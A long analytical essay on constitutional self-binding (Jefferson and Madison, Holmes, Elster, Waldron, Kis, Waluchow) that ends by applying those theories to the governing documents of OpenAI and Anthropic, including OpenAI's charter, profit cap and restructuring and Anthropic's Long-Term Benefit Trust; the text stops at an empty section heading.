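Jefferson expected the reply that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal is not equivalent to expiry, because the people cannot easily assemble, factions take over legislatures and every proposal meets obstacles. Automatic expiry requires a law's supporters to win a majority to keep it, rather than requiring its opponents to get it repealed. Elster's property clause could survive with the support of 34 percent, but under Jefferson's rule its defenders would need a majority every 19 years.

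Madison replied in February 1790. He feared that a government with a fixed end date might expire before anyone had agreed on its replacement. He thought regular revision would stir up factions and deprive the government of the respect that people feel for old institutions. If property laws lapsed, he expected violent struggles between people who wanted to revive them and people who wanted different ones. He thought later generations could fairly inherit some debts, such as the cost of a war that had saved the country from conquest.

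Madison then asked what gave Jefferson's majority the right to decide for everyone. He thought the right came from an agreement people had made for convenience, not from nature, and that strictly speaking this first agreement required everyone's consent. If a new generation is not bound by the old one's rules, it has no duty to obey majorities either, and would have to agree unanimously to majority rule before it could decide anything by vote.

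Madison's solution was tacit consent, which would not be self-binding by Elster's 1979 standard. Sánchez-Cuenca objects that silence may show only that a constitution is hard to change. Madison's question about majorities is still a good one, even if tacit consent does not answer it well. Jefferson's scheme also depends on inherited rules that the living could not change, since somebody has to decide in advance that a constitution expires after 19 years, who may vote on the next one and how many votes it needs.

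Jefferson later made a milder proposal, suggesting in 1816 that Virginia's constitution should provide for its own revision every 19 or 20 years. New York has a similar rule. Every 20 years the state must ask voters whether to call a convention, and the existing constitution stays in force unless they approve a new one. In 2017 they voted against a convention by a large margin. The rule avoids the gap in government that Madison feared, and it lets voters reopen the constitution without first persuading the legislature. They still inherit the constitution, but unlike most people, they have been asked whether to reconsider it.

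### Which rules the argument covers

Holmes's argument works best where having a rule matters more than which rule it is. A country needs rules for when elections take place, who can vote and how to count the votes. A date in May might be no better than one in November, but voters and candidates all have to turn up on the same day.

The argument also covers some limits on majorities. Voters who never hear the opposition cannot make much of a choice, and a majority that silences its critics deprives later voters of the means to replace it. A ban on censorship therefore protects later voters' ability to govern themselves. St. John, in a review of *Passions and Constraint*, notes that many liberals defend such limits as individual rights, whereas Holmes defends them because they support democracy. Holmes applies similar reasoning to limits on officials, arguing that a government with less arbitrary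 power can be better at mobilising resources for common purposes. The English crown's borrowing after 1688 is a good example.

Other rights are harder to defend in this way. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes quotes Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1943 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. Jackson wrote that the purpose of a bill of rights was to put certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities and officials". The children were Jehovah's Witnesses, whose religion forbade the salute. A country can hold free elections and still make children salute its flag, so the needs of democracy protect them less than a right that belongs to them as individuals.

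A property clause is even less like a rule of grammar. Legislatures can meet, debate and pass laws whether or not the constitution stops them from redistributing land. Voters arguably need some secure property to stand up to the government. That might justify protecting everyone's home and livelihood, but it would hardly justify letting 34 percent of a legislature block any redistribution.

Unequal representation is a more awkward case, because a legislature does need some rule for distributing seats. Giving each American state two senators meets that need, but it also gives Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, as many senators as California, with about 39 million. The need for some rule is no reason to prefer this one to seats in proportion to population, and even less of a reason to make it almost impossible to change.

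Constitution makers also choose procedures for the results they expect. At Philadelphia, Madison defended long terms for senators partly as a protection for property. He warned that the poor might one day outnumber the rich and "secretly sigh for a more equal distribution" of life's blessings. A rule setting senators' terms looks like a plain enabling rule, but Madison recommended long terms partly to keep certain laws from passing.

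Sánchez-Cuenca accepts that constitutional rules enable people to act, but argues that they differ from the rules of grammar, which nobody gains by breaking. Constitutions affect who gets what, so if they could be amended without difficulty, some group would always gain by changing them. This is why, in his view, constitutions need entrenchment, unlike languages. But entrenchment also preserves the advantage of whoever did well out of the first set of rules.

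In a 1996 essay that Sánchez-Cuenca discusses, Holmes described politicians in post-communist Eastern Europe using constitutional reform as a weapon in their struggle for power. He asked why anyone should treat "myopic political bargains made under turbulent circumstances" as closed to renegotiation. This is close to Elster's view of what constitution-makers want, but Holmes was the leading defender of constitutional precommitment, and he wrote the essay four years before *Ulysses Unbound*.

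### What a procedure rules out

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose broader objection is that later majorities may disagree with the makers, accepts that a community needs a procedure but denies that choosing one is precommitment. In Kis's summary, Waldron calls it "procedural pre-decision". Ulysses wanted to prevent one particular act, whereas a community that adopts majority voting is not trying to prevent anything in particular, and whatever the majority decides will be valid. On this view, Holmes defends procedures well but is wrong to treat that as a defence of self-binding.

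Waldron's point applies better to simple majority voting than to other procedures. A two-thirds rule mentions no particular law, but it favours existing law, so anyone who knows that law can tell which side the rule helps.

Kis, by contrast, thinks that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, and calls this epistemic asymmetry. If all procedures were equally reliable, he says, Waldron would be right. Unlike cognitive asymmetry, epistemic asymmetry does not require anyone to be drunk or bewitched. A group may know that one procedure leads to more mistakes than another without knowing what those mistakes will be. It can then adopt the better procedure to stop itself from using the worse one.

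His main example compares an elected assembly with direct votes by all citizens, which Rousseau preferred. A theorem of Condorcet's seems to support Rousseau. Suppose that one of two options is correct, and that each voter, judging independently, has the same chance of choosing it. The chance that the majority will be right then depends on the number of voters:

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 101 voters | Majority of 1,001 voters |
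|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Kis objects that each voter's chance of being right does not stay the same as the electorate grows. Among millions of voters, one vote almost never decides the result, so a citizen who spends weeks studying a question gains next to nothing by it, and most people sensibly don't bother. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out, but some mistakes go mostly in one direction. People underestimate what public services cost when they do not see all the taxes that pay for them, for example, and they tend to misjudge the interests of groups they know little about. Once the average voter is wrong more often than right, the second row of the table applies, and adding voters makes the result worse.

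Kis argues that representatives have more reason than voters to be well informed. Public affairs are their job, they can pay for advice with public money, and their votes are much more likely to matter. They also have to win support outside their own group to get a majority. This argument rests on incentives rather than a count of good and bad decisions, and some incentives work against it. Kis admits that representatives sometimes go along with voters' mistakes to keep their seats.

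He also assumes that citizens and officials are public-spirited, which makes the argument easier to accept in theory than to use in a real constitutional convention. Anyone can claim that a procedure that favours them is also the wiser one, as the delegates who wanted property qualifications for the upper house did. Kis does offer the losing side a kind of test. If a citizen has good grounds to think that another workable procedure would lead to fewer mistakes, she may reasonably suspect that the majority keeps the present one for its own benefit. She can then say that the procedure does not treat her as an equal.

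This reply succeeds against Waldron's claim that choosing a procedure can never be precommitment. It does less to answer Elster, who wanted to know why people had actually adopted a rule. Kis gives makers a reason to choose the more reliable procedure, but he does not show that any makers chose it for that reason. Holmes's argument has the same limit, but much of Elster's criticism does not affect it because it does not depend on the makers' motives. Even if the delegates who made the American constitution were as partisan as Elster believed, they still left their successors a Congress that could pass laws.

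Elster's charge that makers bind other people is therefore too simple for rules like these, which help successors act together as well as limiting them. But when several rules would have let them act together, the makers must still defend their choice, and who benefits from it matters more than who is bound. In the flooded valley, either way of voting would let the residents reach a decision. Founders who wanted a dam could adopt the rule that the option with the most votes wins and require two-thirds to change it. The 60 residents who preferred a wall would then have a workable way to decide together but would still get a dam.

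## Waldron: a later majority that disagrees is not a Ulysses who has lost his reason

People disagree about rights, as the residents of the valley disagreed about a dam. In many countries judges have the last word on rights, because they can strike down laws they think violate the constitution, a power called judicial review. One defence of judicial review is that the people bound themselves when they adopted a bill of rights, so a judge who overrules the legislature is holding them to their own decision. Jeremy Waldron attacked this defence in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and again in chapter 12 of *Law and Disagreement* (1999).

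Both works came out before *Ulysses Unbound*, so Waldron was not replying to it. Elster asked why people adopt constitutions, while Waldron asked whether calling a constitution self-binding justifies judges in overruling a legislature. The answer to Waldron's question could be no even if every maker had sincerely meant to restrain himself.

Waldron does not oppose rights. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on his book, explains his view that people can believe in a moral right without wanting to make it law, and can want it in law without wanting to stop an ordinary vote from changing it. He also denies that judicial review is democratic just because voters once approved it. If the people voted to try a dictatorship, democratic principles might be a reason to let them, but the dictatorship would still not be democratic.

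The comparison with Ulysses offers something better than a past vote, because Ulysses arguably stayed in charge of himself while he was tied up. Kis reconstructs Waldron's case against the comparison, which has roughly these premises:

1. Self-binding respects people's autonomy when they are thinking clearly as they give the order and will not be when the temptation comes.
2. A majority that wants to change a constitutional right is usually thinking clearly, and has reached a different view in good faith.
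3. An earlier majority has no better claim than a later one to be the people's true voice.
4. Whoever holds people to their plan must follow their instructions, and not decide for them what the plan should be.
5. Judges who apply abstract rights have to use their own judgement.
6. Brief panics do happen, but a compulsory delay would deal with them and still leave the decision to the majority.

### Changing one's mind

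In one comparison, Waldron describes a drinker who hands a friend the car keys at the start of a party. He denies that a democratic people swings between sober and drunk like this. Its members disagree about rights all the time, and most of them are rational.

People can change their deepest convictions without losing their reason. In *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), a reply to Waldron, Waluchow mentions religious conversion and young radicals who become committed conservatives in middle age. Suppose an atheist of thirty asks a friend never to let a priest near his deathbed, whatever he says at the time. If he calls for a priest at seventy in a high fever, the friend has good reason to refuse. But suppose he converted at fifty, after years of reading and argument, and has gone to church ever since. A friend who still turned the priest away would be siding with the younger man against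 the older one, who surely knows at least as well what he believes.

If support for a right has fallen from 60 percent of citizens in 1950 to 45 percent today, the distribution of opinion has shifted, but this isn't one person changing their mind, since many of the earlier voters are dead. Waldron saw no reason to treat the 1950 majority as the real people and today's majority as a lapse.

He also thought that a believer in rights should be uneasy about distrusting voters. To say that people have rights is to credit them with the ability to think morally and see beyond their own interests, so it would be strange to then assume that they will use their votes to oppress their neighbours. In a passage that Kis quotes, Waldron describes the attitude behind an entrenched bill of rights as "self-assurance combined with mistrust". Its makers are sure that they have the right principle and suspect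 that anyone who later proposes another is wrong.

The philosopher David Estlund points out that Waldron's argument requires reasonable disagreement, since people also disagree for crazy or vicious reasons. Waldron must therefore hold that someone could reasonably reject any position on rights, which is a much stronger claim than that people disagree. It is plausible for disputes about hate speech or the limits of privacy, but harder to accept for a proposal to jail people for their religion.

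### An order and a principle

Ulysses' order was exact, so his crew could carry it out without any view about what was good for him. But a judge applying a right to "equality" or "freedom of speech" has to decide what the right requires, and people who agree on the words disagree about that.

In 1943 the American Supreme Court reversed a flag-salute ruling that it had made by eight votes to one three years earlier. Nobody had amended the constitution in between, but some justices had changed their minds and others had left the court. Both times the justices believed they were applying the same document, so it is hard to tell which ruling carried out the people's instructions.

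Waldron argues that even if moral questions have right answers, a judge can only act on an opinion about them, because people who disagree about rights have no agreed method for settling the matter, whereas scientists more or less have one. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* finds that text, history and precedent would narrow the judge's choice only a little. Precedent can make rulings more predictable, but earlier judges had to use their own judgement to create it.

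Waldron thinks it matters who decides, even when the decision is bad. If a legislature decides wrongly about a right, citizens can at least tell themselves that they "made their own mistake", but if a court does, they lose the right without having had a say.

Still, even an order as exact as Ulysses' may require some judgement from the people carrying it out. If the ship had caught fire beside the island, he would have wanted the crew to untie him, though he had told them not to. So people can bind themselves and still rely to some extent on the judgement of others. The dispute is over how much, and over whether the person who gave the order can do anything about it afterwards.

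### Waiting instead of forbidding

Waldron accepts that whole communities can panic. But a panic is short, and he thinks a delay is enough. If a legislature has to vote twice, several months apart, its members can calm down between the votes, and the majority still decides. Two-thirds rules and judicial review keep obstructing the majority long after everyone is calm. Elster had also recommended delay against passion, for much the same reason.

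Elster's other reasons for self-binding are harder to fit into the argument, because premise 1 does not cover every case. In his game of promises, Eve was thinking clearly when she gave up the power to break her word, and a delay would not have made Adam trust her.

A bill of rights can contain a promise of this kind. Suppose a minority lays down its arms, or joins a federation, in return for a guarantee that it may run its own schools. Thirty years later the majority decides in good faith that all children should attend the same schools. Waldron's argument shows that this majority has not lost its reason, but the minority can reply that it gave something up for the guarantee and is still owed its schools. A judge who agrees is enforcing a bargain between two groups and need not appeal to the people's true self.

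In practice, courts may also work mainly by delaying laws. The legal scholar William Eskridge, quoted at length in *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights*, thinks Waldron exaggerates the power of judges. He argues that the American Supreme Court cannot hold out against popular outrage and has been most effective at slowing rash laws. If he is right, judicial review does roughly what Waldron wants a waiting period to do, though nobody can say in advance how long the wait will be. A court that seldom departs far from public opinion threatens majorities less, but it also protects unpopular minorities less.

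### Kis: correction in place of instructions

Kis grants that people disagree in good faith and that judges must use their own judgement, but he objects that Waldron's argument, if sound, would rule out parliaments too. Representatives are a tiny part of the population, they are free to vote as they think best, and most citizens may disagree with their decisions. If a people governs itself only when its agents follow exact orders, a country with an elected parliament does not govern itself. Rousseau accepted that conclusion, but Waldron cannot, because he defends elected legislatures.

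Kis illustrates how loose the voters' control is by imagining a woman who wants a certain policy and votes for the party that promises it unconditionally, over a rival that would adopt it only under certain conditions. After the election, the winners honestly conclude that the policy is a mistake under any conditions. Her vote has made the policy less likely, and she cannot legally enforce the promise, but she can help to remove the party at the next election. In Kis's model, this power to correct officials afterwards replaces the power to instruct them beforehand.

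Voters cannot remove constitutional judges, so the model needs another way to correct their rulings. Kis relies on amendment, which he thinks should be difficult but possible for "a broad and enduring legislative coalition" with sustained public support. A simple majority can also rewrite the law to meet the judges' objections, keep the parts it cares about most and wait for the next case. Over several rounds, some judges or legislators may change their minds.

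This control is weaker than voters' control over parliament. If 58 percent of voters dislike a statute, they can usually elect a parliament that will repeal it. But if an amendment takes two-thirds, the same majority cannot override a court ruling, which stands until the judges change their minds or new judges arrive. Kis therefore needs a reason to trust judges more than a majority on some questions.

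Kis's argument holds even if no voter or politician is wicked. Suppose a party cares about justice but knows that a pivotal group of voters holds a mistaken belief about a minority. If the party defies these voters, it will lose to a rival that would do more damage. Kis thinks the party may be justified in giving way, and that this is tolerable for ordinary policy. But people who lose a right because a party needed votes elsewhere have a serious complaint. Judges do not need the votes, and they have to hear anyone who brings a proper case, including people whose group is too small to interest any party.

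Waldron's book replies to arguments of this kind that people disagree about who reasons best about rights as well as about the rights themselves. Some trust disinterested judges. Others think that people with a stake in the matter will decide more responsibly, or that scholarly cleverness interferes with clear thinking. Kis's argument is stronger than simple praise for the wisdom of judges, because we can see why a politician might pander without first agreeing on what rights people have. But he identifies only one source of error, and he admits that judges lack the benefits of having to answer to voters. An official who never faces an election also has less reason to find out how people live.

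Waldron's answer also creates a problem for his own position. If disagreement about the merits of judges counts against judicial review, disagreement about the merits of majority rule ought to count against majority rule. *Constitutions as Living Trees* makes this objection and quotes Waldron's own admission that we seem to be "in a bind". Since people disagree about which results are good, he cannot defend majority voting by its results and has to defend it as the procedure that gives everyone's opinion equal respect. But a reasonable person might care more about protecting certain rights.

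### Waluchow's living tree

Waldron wrote that anyone who thinks the story of Ulysses is a good model for constitutional politics "is an idiot". Wil Waluchow, a Canadian legal philosopher, replied in an article subtitled *An Idiot Defends* that there was considerable truth in the comparison. But he did not think a bill of rights should settle particular questions in advance.

He used the image of a living tree, which comes from the 1929 case that opened Canada's Senate to women. On this view, judges develop constitutional rights case by case, as English judges developed the common law, and revise earlier rulings when circumstances or moral understanding change. Waluchow (2015) later argued more generally that a constitution is much more than its written text and that it is a mistake to hold interpreters to the original intentions.

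This makes adopting a bill of rights look less arrogant than Waldron suggested. Even people who reason carefully have to deal with conflicting evidence, vague concepts and the influence of their own backgrounds, which the philosopher John Rawls called the burdens of judgment. Waluchow argues that responsible citizens can recognise these burdens and ask a body less affected by some of them to review their decisions, without having to imagine their future selves as predators.

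However, it also makes the constitution less like Ulysses' order to tie him to the mast. The crew knew what Ulysses had ordered, whereas citizens who adopt a living constitution are asking other people to judge questions nobody has thought of yet. Living voters therefore have more reason to complain about the judges, even if they have less reason to complain about the dead.

In a 2007 book, Waluchow tried to meet this difficulty by distinguishing a community's authentic commitments from its mere opinions. Stoljar (2009) examines this solution in *Waluchow on Moral Opinions and Moral Commitments*. A wish is authentic only if it is sincere, well informed and consistent with the person's basic beliefs and values. A drunk who demands his car keys fails this test, and so, perhaps, does a patient who says she wants to die although she has always believed that God requires her to preserve her life.

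Waluchow applies the test to an imaginary democracy called Demos. The majority there wants to stop a small minority, the Venusians, from using their own language, the only one they speak fluently. Demos has long been committed to equality, and Waluchow argues that a wish based on fear or prejudice is inauthentic because it conflicts with that commitment. A judge who struck down such a ban would then be following the community's own values and would not need special insight into morality.

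But the patient may have stopped believing in God. Her wish conflicts with her old convictions whether she is confused or has thought the matter over and changed her mind, so her daughter would have to find out how she reached her view. A judge in Demos would have to find this out about millions of people.

Fear can cloud people's thinking much as alcohol does, but Stoljar objects that some of the failings Waluchow calls inauthentic are moral ones. A voter may understand exactly what the language law would do to the Venusians and not care. A judge who dismisses that voter's wish is relying on a moral standard, and Waluchow's critics say that people disagree about such standards. A purely factual search for a community's commitments would not always protect minorities either. Waluchow himself notes that much South African law in the early twentieth century presupposed racist norms.

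### Commitments that nobody chose

Rothwell's dissertation challenges an assumption that most people on both sides of this debate share, that a commitment is real only if people have chosen it for themselves. Rothwell argues that commitments arise from the natural world or from social practices, whatever anyone has chosen. Once people have a commitment, they can choose to fulfil it, break it or undo it.

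Someone who inherits a house with a public footpath across the garden is in a similar position. The heir never agreed to the path but has to let people use it. The heir can break the commitment by locking the gate, or undo it by getting the path legally closed. If constitutional commitments are like this, the fact that today's citizens did not choose them is no objection. Rothwell goes further, saying that constitutions are not democratic and that this is their purpose.

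This is a reasonable reply to the claim that people cannot have constitutional commitments unless they adopted them, but it does little to answer Waldron. The heir may have to put up with the path, but somebody still has to decide whether walkers may bring motorcycles and how hard it should be to close the path. Rothwell allows that choice may still matter to whether a government is good, and Waldron's objection is mainly about that. The reply also removes what made the comparison with Ulysses attractive, because if people can have a commitment without choosing it, having one does not show that they bound themselves.

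### One ban, repealed twice

Suppose a constitution forbids censorship, and a minority publishes its own newspapers. On Monday a bomb kills forty people, and the police blame extremists from the minority. By Friday 58 percent of parliament has voted to repeal the ban on censorship so that the government can close the minority's newspapers.

Now suppose there was no bomb. For eight years the country has argued about whether the law should punish incitement to racial hatred. Two commissions have reported, and the parties have fought two elections on the question. Again 58 percent of parliament votes to repeal the ban. The outcome depends on the rule for amendment:

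| Votes needed to repeal the ban | After the bomb | After eight years of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds | Fails | Fails |
| Simple majority twice, with a year and an election in between | Probably fails | Probably passes |

The two-thirds rule treats the repeals alike because it measures how many people want a change, not how they came to want it. The delay does distinguish them, at least roughly. This strongly supports Waldron's view that entrenchment is a clumsy remedy for panic.

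Someone still has to enforce the delay. If the government closes the newspapers on Saturday without waiting for a second vote, judges may have to order it to let them reopen. The judges would be overruling elected officials, but they would only be deciding whether a year has passed and parliament has voted again. That question is nearly as exact as Ulysses' order, so Waldron's objection to judges who interpret abstract principles hardly applies.

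Canada has a device that works in the opposite order. As *Constitutions as Living Trees* notes, a Canadian legislature can pass a law that it admits infringes a charter right, but the override lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. An election must be held within that time. After the bomb, a government with this power could close the newspapers at once. Voters would get a chance to reconsider later, but the newspapers might be out of business by then.

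A delay also fails if the fear or hatred lasts. Suppose that a year after the bomb no party can win an election while defending the minority, and parliament confirms the repeal. Elster had seen something like this in Bulgaria, where the majority's hostility to the Turkish minority was lasting. Waldron's argument may not extend to such a country. In *The core of the case against judicial review*, he makes four assumptions about a society's democratic institutions, its courts, its commitment to rights and its disagreement about what those rights are, and he discusses societies that don't meet them separately. But the people in our example would disagree about whether their society meets them. The majority would say that it had thought carefully about public safety, while the minority would say that it had faced the same prejudice for a year.

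Kis's model works best against this lasting hostility because his judges do not have to win the next election. But those judges can also block the hate-speech law after eight years of honest debate, and Kis would have to tell its supporters to redraft it or build a larger coalition. Judges may also share the public's fear. Waluchow compares the fear behind his imaginary language law to the fear that led to the internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. In 1944 the American Supreme Court upheld the order excluding them from the West Coast.

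The vote after the bomb would be an easy case for Waluchow, since a frightened parliament was acting against the country's settled beliefs. The later vote is harder. Judges who think that a constitution should grow might see eight years of debate as growth or as a long betrayal of free speech, and his test for authentic commitments does not settle which it is. Rothwell distinguishes undoing a commitment, as in a lawful repeal, from breaking it, as in closing the newspapers in defiance of the ban. But parliament could do either in a panic or after careful thought.

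### Where Waldron and Elster meet

Waldron and the later Elster both deny that a society is like one person whose earlier self may command the later one. Both think a rule that outlasts the majority that supported it gives one group power over another. But Elster would put some minority rights beyond the reach of any majority, while Waldron would leave even those to the legislature.

Elster's argument and Waldron's don't depend on each other. Waldron could agree with Elster that the Hungarian assembly bound itself when it created its constitutional court, and still ask why the court's reading of a vague clause should override a parliament elected twenty years later. And if Waldron is wrong because courts do protect rights better than legislatures, we still wouldn't know why anyone created them. Judges may later be able to use a free-speech clause to protect everyone's newspapers, even if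 its makers wrote it only to protect their own party's.

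## Whom the founding documents of AI companies bind

A company's founders write its charter much as an assembly writes a constitution. Some founders of AI companies have added boards, trusts and promises, hoping these would keep the business safe once it could make a great deal of money. Elster, Shapiro and Waldron wrote about states, so applying their theories to these companies means allowing for some differences between the two.

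The biggest difference between a company and a society is that a state's courts and officials can enforce a company's charter, even after its directors no longer want to follow it. Elster thought that a society usually has no outside party to enforce its commitments. Founders could therefore bind themselves more tightly than constitution-makers can. Whether they have done so depends on who can amend or waive each provision, and on what happened when keeping it became expensive.

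### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its 2018 Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

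This clause is about as close to Ulysses' order as a company document gets. OpenAI foresaw the temptation to keep racing after a careful rival had pulled ahead, and it named the act it wanted to prevent. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later statement of OpenAI's strategy, listed the clause among the parts of the company's structure that were supposed to align its incentives with a good outcome.

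But the Charter gave no outsider the power to enforce the promise, and OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close enough to AGI, careful enough and committed to the right values. Suppose its leaders privately thought that a careful rival had a 60 percent chance of success within two years. They could say 45 percent, or say that the rival was careless, and no one could prove them wrong. The promise was little more than a resolution by Elster's 1979 conditions, which required a causal process in the outside world.

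Nobody has reported OpenAI invoking the clause, although some of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as a stated purpose. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had given up the commitment to step aside. Earlier that month, Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that no one would have the ring. This is a serious argument against helping any single project, even a careful one, to reach AGI first, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop. Waldron's distinction between changing one's mind and giving in to temptation is hard for outsiders to apply, and the Charter left that judgment to OpenAI.

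### A ceiling on profits

By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than donors were likely to give. It set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap, the company would have a motive to "capture value without bound" and might deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

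Under OpenAI's profit cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the investment earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap limited investors directly and founders only indirectly, since managers have less reason to pursue profits that their investors cannot collect. The arrangement fits Shapiro's idea of a two-sided contract well, because investors accepted a ceiling to get a share in the company and OpenAI accepted investors because it needed the money.

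A cap on returns of 100 times the investment restrains hardly anyone until a company becomes enormously valuable, and by then OpenAI wanted much more capital. In October 2025 it restructured and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, which have no cap. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the cap and received a 26 percent stake. The parties to a contract can generally change it if they all agree, but OpenAI had justified the cap by citing a danger to the public, who were not a party to the contract.

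### Four days without Altman

The nonprofit's board could also dismiss the chief executive, and in June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that he thought this was important. The board fired him on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

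Ulysses' crew kept rowing when he begged to be released, but OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board that had dismissed him. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them. But on Shapiro's account, such a right works only if the people around the chief executive accept it, and OpenAI's employees did not treat the board's decision as final. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a high price.

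The board's reasons for the dismissal are still disputed. An independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, while Gioino writes that safety was reportedly part of the reason. In either case, the board was not enforcing the Charter's promise to help a rival. Still, the structure did restrain a founder who had helped create it and had publicly praised it five months earlier. He lost his job under it, though for less than a week.

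The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, whose work Gioino describes, think the episode shows that directors with power to override investors can damage the mission they are supposed to protect. Altman stayed, the directors who distrusted him lost their seats, and safety researchers later left. Fried objects that these directors ended up with the opposite of what they wanted, though he does not say they were wrong about Altman. Another interpretation is that they had the authority to make the decision but too few allies to carry it out, in which case the remedy might be a board with more support instead of one with less power.

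### The attorneys general as an outside party

The 2025 restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors and can remove them. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, it could restructure only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, did not object.

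California and Delaware both set conditions. California's memorandum authorizes the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general announced that on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly making grants.

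OpenAI is the clearest case of founders being constrained by their own earlier choice. In 2015 they announced that they wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That motive is fairly close to self-binding, since they were choosing a legal form that would keep them from working for investors. Ten years later Altman and OpenAI's investors wanted a more ordinary company, but they had to satisfy public officials to get one. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI had never really chosen its arrangements "except for the initial nonprofit structure", which limited how it could change when it needed money.

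The conditions were a bargain in which OpenAI got permission to raise money on ordinary terms and the officials got continued control by the nonprofit. Neither side was guarding against its own future weakness, so Shapiro's model fits better than that of Ulysses.

It is less certain how much the settlement will restrain Altman. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill remarked that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce this problem, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's internal policy, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to be willing to overrule him.

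Fried doubts that these directors are any more constrained than those of 2023, and says that Altman selected them. He also would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for easier terms if the structure got in the way of selling shares to the public. The attorneys general might agree, but OpenAI would at least have to ask them, which it did not have to do when it changed its description of its mission. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" eventually disappeared. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, dates the deletion to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one. Fried thinks that losing the word matters little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety.

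Musk, who had helped to found and pay for OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. By then he was running a competing AI company, and emails that OpenAI published show that in 2017 he had discussed a for-profit version under his own control. Seip would have recognised a maker who came to value the rules once they limited somebody else. In May 2026 a federal jury rejected the $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk therefore could not hold the other founders to the original plan. The attorneys general, who had no competing company, had got further by negotiating.

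### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on, but its founders thought this was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors balance the public interest against investors' returns but makes them accountable only to stockholders. The founders therefore designed a trust that elects some of the directors and whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first ones.

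The founders gave up control of the board in stages. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust began with one of five directors. It would get a second and then a third, enough for a majority, as time passed or as the company raised certain amounts of money. This is a good example of self-binding because the founders put the transfer into a legal document while they were still in control. Raising more money would increase the temptation to put profit first, but it would also increase the trust's power.

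The trust has had a majority only briefly. The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. In April 2026 the trust appointed its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, but another of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the seat was still empty in October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. The trustees lacked a majority only because they had not filled their own seat.

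In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the new arrangements further limit the trust's power. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and leave the decision to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The trust is therefore guaranteed its choice for only three of the seven seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and another of its founders, sits on the committee. Stock exchange rules normally reserve such committees for independent directors, but exempt companies with a controlling shareholder.

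The trust's other powers are modest. It receives advance notice of certain major actions but has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If managers wanted to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model, the trustees would have to act through the directors they had elected. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on such a decision.

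### Who can overrule the trustees

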